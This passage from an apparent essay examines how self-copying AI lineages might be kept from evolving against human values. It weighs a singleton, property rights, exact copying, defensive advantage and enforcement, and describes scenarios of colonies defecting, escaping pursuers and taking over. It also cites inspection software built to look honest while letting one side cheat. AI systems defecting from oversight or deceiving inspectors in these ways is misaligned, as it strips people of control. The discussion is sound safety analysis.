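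A society could also let harmful variants arise and suppress each one only once it became common, much as police keep crime at a tolerable level without eliminating it. A variant that gains 1% per generation on the rest takes more than 900 generations to grow from one system in a million to one in a hundred, while one that doubles relative to the rest each generation takes about 13. Waiting could therefore work against variants that save a few resources by giving up a hobby. It would be much riskier if consciousness turned out to require a lot of resources, because systems without it might take over before people agreed on how to test for consciousness.

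Bostrom's two possible remedies are to prevent such variants altogether or to change which traits selection favors. It is too late for prevention, because some people alive today would eagerly copy themselves and give up leisure to make more copies. The second remedy could include taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing minds that do their own thinking, but a country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals.

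### A singleton

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution reliably. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. It has no outside competitors, so it can sustain policies that reduce output. A smaller power with the same policies would lose ground to its competitors, and might abandon the policies as soon as it foresaw this.

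This argument assumes that a power that falls behind economically will eventually lose its territory or independence. If a less productive region could defend itself forever, it could also protect whatever it valued.

A singleton on Earth could shut down a defecting lineage before it grew large, but this would be much harder between the stars. In Hanson's account of the frontier, complete coordination would require settlers with nearly the same personality who worked to stop their neighbours, their descendants and even their own future selves from deviating. Early on, richer and more advanced forces from near Earth could catch up with anyone who broke away, but they would lose that advantage once growth and innovation near Earth slowed.

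Suppose, for example, that defectors leave at half the speed of light and pursuers follow ten years later at 90% of it. The pursuers catch up 22.5 years after the defectors left, about 11 light years from home. If the defectors can travel at 90% of light speed and the pursuers at 99%, the pursuers catch up after 110 years, 99 light years from home. If both travel at the same top speed, the pursuers never catch up. Hanson thinks one or two settlers determined to win no matter what could be enough to set off the race, given enough generations.

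Bostrom proposes that the singleton give every colonising system a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that all successors must share this desire. It could postpone settling space until it knew how to do this, then make the checks stricter as technology improved. The method would have to be extremely reliable. If the singleton settled 100 billion stars and each new colony had a one-in-a-trillion chance of defecting, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one defection. If the chance were one in a billion, about 100 colonies would be expected to defect. A defector surrounded by loyal colonies might not expand far, but one at the frontier could have open space ahead of it.

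It is also unclear whether a singleton would form or last. Assadi notes that life and human societies have both tended to organise on ever larger scales, yet no state has ever ruled the whole world. A sudden change in growth could make that possible. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. But even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

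### Property rights

Enforceable property rights would protect slower lineages without anyone having to decide which ways of life are worth protecting. A lineage that used half its energy to compose music could not lose that energy to a more efficient neighbour. Its share of all resources would still shrink if others claimed new territory faster. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because of what that lineage could have done with the territory, though it is a much milder disaster than extinction.

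Suppose 100 lineages each own 1,000 units of energy. In 99 of them, one large system uses all of its lineage's energy. The other lineage copies itself until it has 1,000 systems with one unit each. It then has 91% of the 1,099 systems but still only 1% of the energy. Whether it has taken over depends on whether one counts systems or resources. If every system had a vote, though, the lineage would have a majority and could soon change the property laws.

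One defecting lineage therefore cannot restart competition for everyone's resources as long as the others can enforce their rights. Bostrom doubts that they always could. Efficient lineages might become powerful enough to rob the others or to obtain laws in their favour. Owners might also change their values, or sell to the highest bidder, which would often be a more efficient lineage. Property rights to existing holdings also do not settle who gets unclaimed stars.

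Groups can sometimes enforce limits without a ruler. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences in the 1970s and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day, and policed the system themselves, which was easier because everyone could see who was fishing where. AI lineages might find it harder to watch one another, especially if they are light years apart.

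Rivals could hand over large deposits that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it. If they built robots, they would have to trust the software. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write code for nuclear inspections that looked honest but let one side cheat. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could keep weapons that it claimed to have dismantled.

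### Exact copying

Exact copying would also end selection within a lineage. Some of Hintze's models evolved it by themselves, and engineers could build it in deliberately.

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose error correction for self-replicating machines on the Moon. One simple method is to store three copies of the instructions and use whatever at least two agree on. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error at a given place, the chance that two have an error there is only about three in a trillion. More efficient codes exist, and the resources they need grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

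Large files still need extra checks. Ellery and Eiben consider one error in $10^{15}$ bits a desirable rate. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 220 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, so about one copy in 4,500 would contain an error at that rate. Bostrom suggests checking each copy against the original several times before starting it, which should catch nearly all of these errors.

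Designers can also make errors fatal. Yudkowsky describes a proposal to encrypt a machine's instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole text. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, also discuss how to build replicators that cannot evolve. They note that von Neumann, by contrast, designed a machine that could survive some mutations because he wanted to understand how machines might become more complex.

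Construction mistakes are not normally inherited, but some could spread even if the instructions never changed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a warning that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault.

Yudkowsky replies that such faults would rarely give a machine a large reproductive advantage. In his example, a machine normally copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a lucky fault cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. The faulty lineage would then need about 100 million generations to double in size relative to the others. Starting from one machine, about 190 doublings would produce as many machines as there are atoms in the solar system, so growth would stop long before the fault made any difference.

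Learning is a bigger problem for both AI systems and superorganisms. Bostrom adds that new abilities, or new combinations of modules, may have unforeseen effects. A system could give a trusted earlier copy of itself the power to undo such changes. Assadi, who draws on work by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, expects AI systems to be able to preserve complex values indefinitely through error correction, and to reset themselves if their goals drift. But Bostrom thinks a society that allowed no experiments or reorganisation would be undesirable in itself.

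Exact copying also prevents change only in the lineages that practise it. Any lineage that kept varying could continue to improve while the others stayed the same. A single variant with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, but if 50 such variants arose independently, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would spread.

Yudkowsky argues that complex new adaptations need many rounds of selection, with accurate inheritance and frequent births throughout. A reader of his essay answered that one round can do great damage. If a machine lost the circuit meant to stop it from replicating, its descendants could multiply without evolving further. Ellery and Eiben therefore want other safeguards. Their machines would depend on salt from Earth and on metals from one central supply on the Moon, so people could stop replication by withholding either. They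 conclude that error correction may slow evolution rather than end it, and warn that partial control is dangerous because it creates an illusion of control.

### Defensive advantage

A lineage that can hold its territory against any attacker does not have to keep up with its rivals. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were once in this position. Farmers displaced foragers on the continents but could not reach places such as the Andaman Islands until ships improved.

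How much freedom this gives depends on the strength of the advantage. Suppose an attacker has to use $k$ times as many resources as the defender does. An attack stops being profitable once the defender spends a fraction

$$f = \frac{1}{k}$$

of what the territory is worth on defence. If $k$ is 100, a lineage can keep its territory safe with 1% of its value and use the rest as it likes. If $k$ is 2, it has to spend half. If $k$ is 1, nothing is left over.

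Hanson's view that interstellar invaders would use more resources than they gained amounts to assuming a high $k$. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. Assadi puts this tens of billions of years away and considers it unclear whether technology will favour defence before then. Attackers may also want to destroy a rival rather than take its resources, and Hanson thinks long-range weapons might make destruction feasible even if conquest is not.

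If defenders have a strong advantage, one defector cannot restart selection everywhere, because it can fill only its own territory with copies. A defector within a lineage is more dangerous than one outside it, because a lineage that keeps out every invader can still lose its territory to its own copies, like the superorganisms whose members stop cooperating. Defensive advantage therefore works best together with exact copying or good internal policing.

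Assadi uses these limits to estimate the chance of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. If nothing else can prevent such a future, its probability is at least the chance that there is no world government, no strong agreement between several powers, and no strong defensive advantage. For example, someone who gives each of these three safeguards a 50% chance of failing, given that the others have failed, should put the probability at 12.5% or more. To put it below 1%, they would need to be about 78% confident in each safeguard, again given that the others have failed.

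The calculation sets aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. It also assumes the list is complete, which Yudkowsky's argument gives some reason to doubt. If AI systems copied themselves exactly and almost never died, competition might have little effect even without any of the three safeguards.

### Four long-run outcomes

Different assumptions lead to very different populations.

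| Outcome | What has to be true | What could prevent or end it |
|---|---|---|
| A crowded population near subsistence | Systems turn spare resources into copies, and no one can stop them | Large economies of scale, or owners who keep others out |
| A few large, stable systems | Large systems use resources better than small ones and can defend what they hold | Parts of a system that break away or compete inside it |
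| A regulated population | A singleton or enforceable agreement covers everyone who can make copies | Defectors beyond the reach of enforcement |
| Extinction of lineages that destroy their own base | Growth depends on what is available now, not on what can be replaced | Restraint that benefits the lineage's own descendants |

Selection would be strongest in the crowded population, if systems were replaced often. A more efficient lineage could survive on fewer resources than its rivals needed, so the subsistence level might keep falling. Selection would be weak among a few large systems, where luck would matter more than small differences in efficiency. A regulated population would again be a breeder setting, with the regulator as the breeder. Several of these outcomes could coexist in places too far apart to affect each other.

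Extinction requires a resource base that a lineage can use up. AI systems can exhaust a stock of fuel, overheat a planet, or ruin the people and factories that supply their chips, but they cannot use future sunlight in advance. Exponential growth makes such a limit arrive suddenly. If use grows by 10% a year, a stock that would last 1,000 years at the current rate lasts only 46, and half of it remains seven years before it runs out.

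If each lineage had its own stock of resources, those that used it carelessly would die out and the careful ones would remain, but if all lineages shared one stock, the careless ones could cause the careful ones to die out too.
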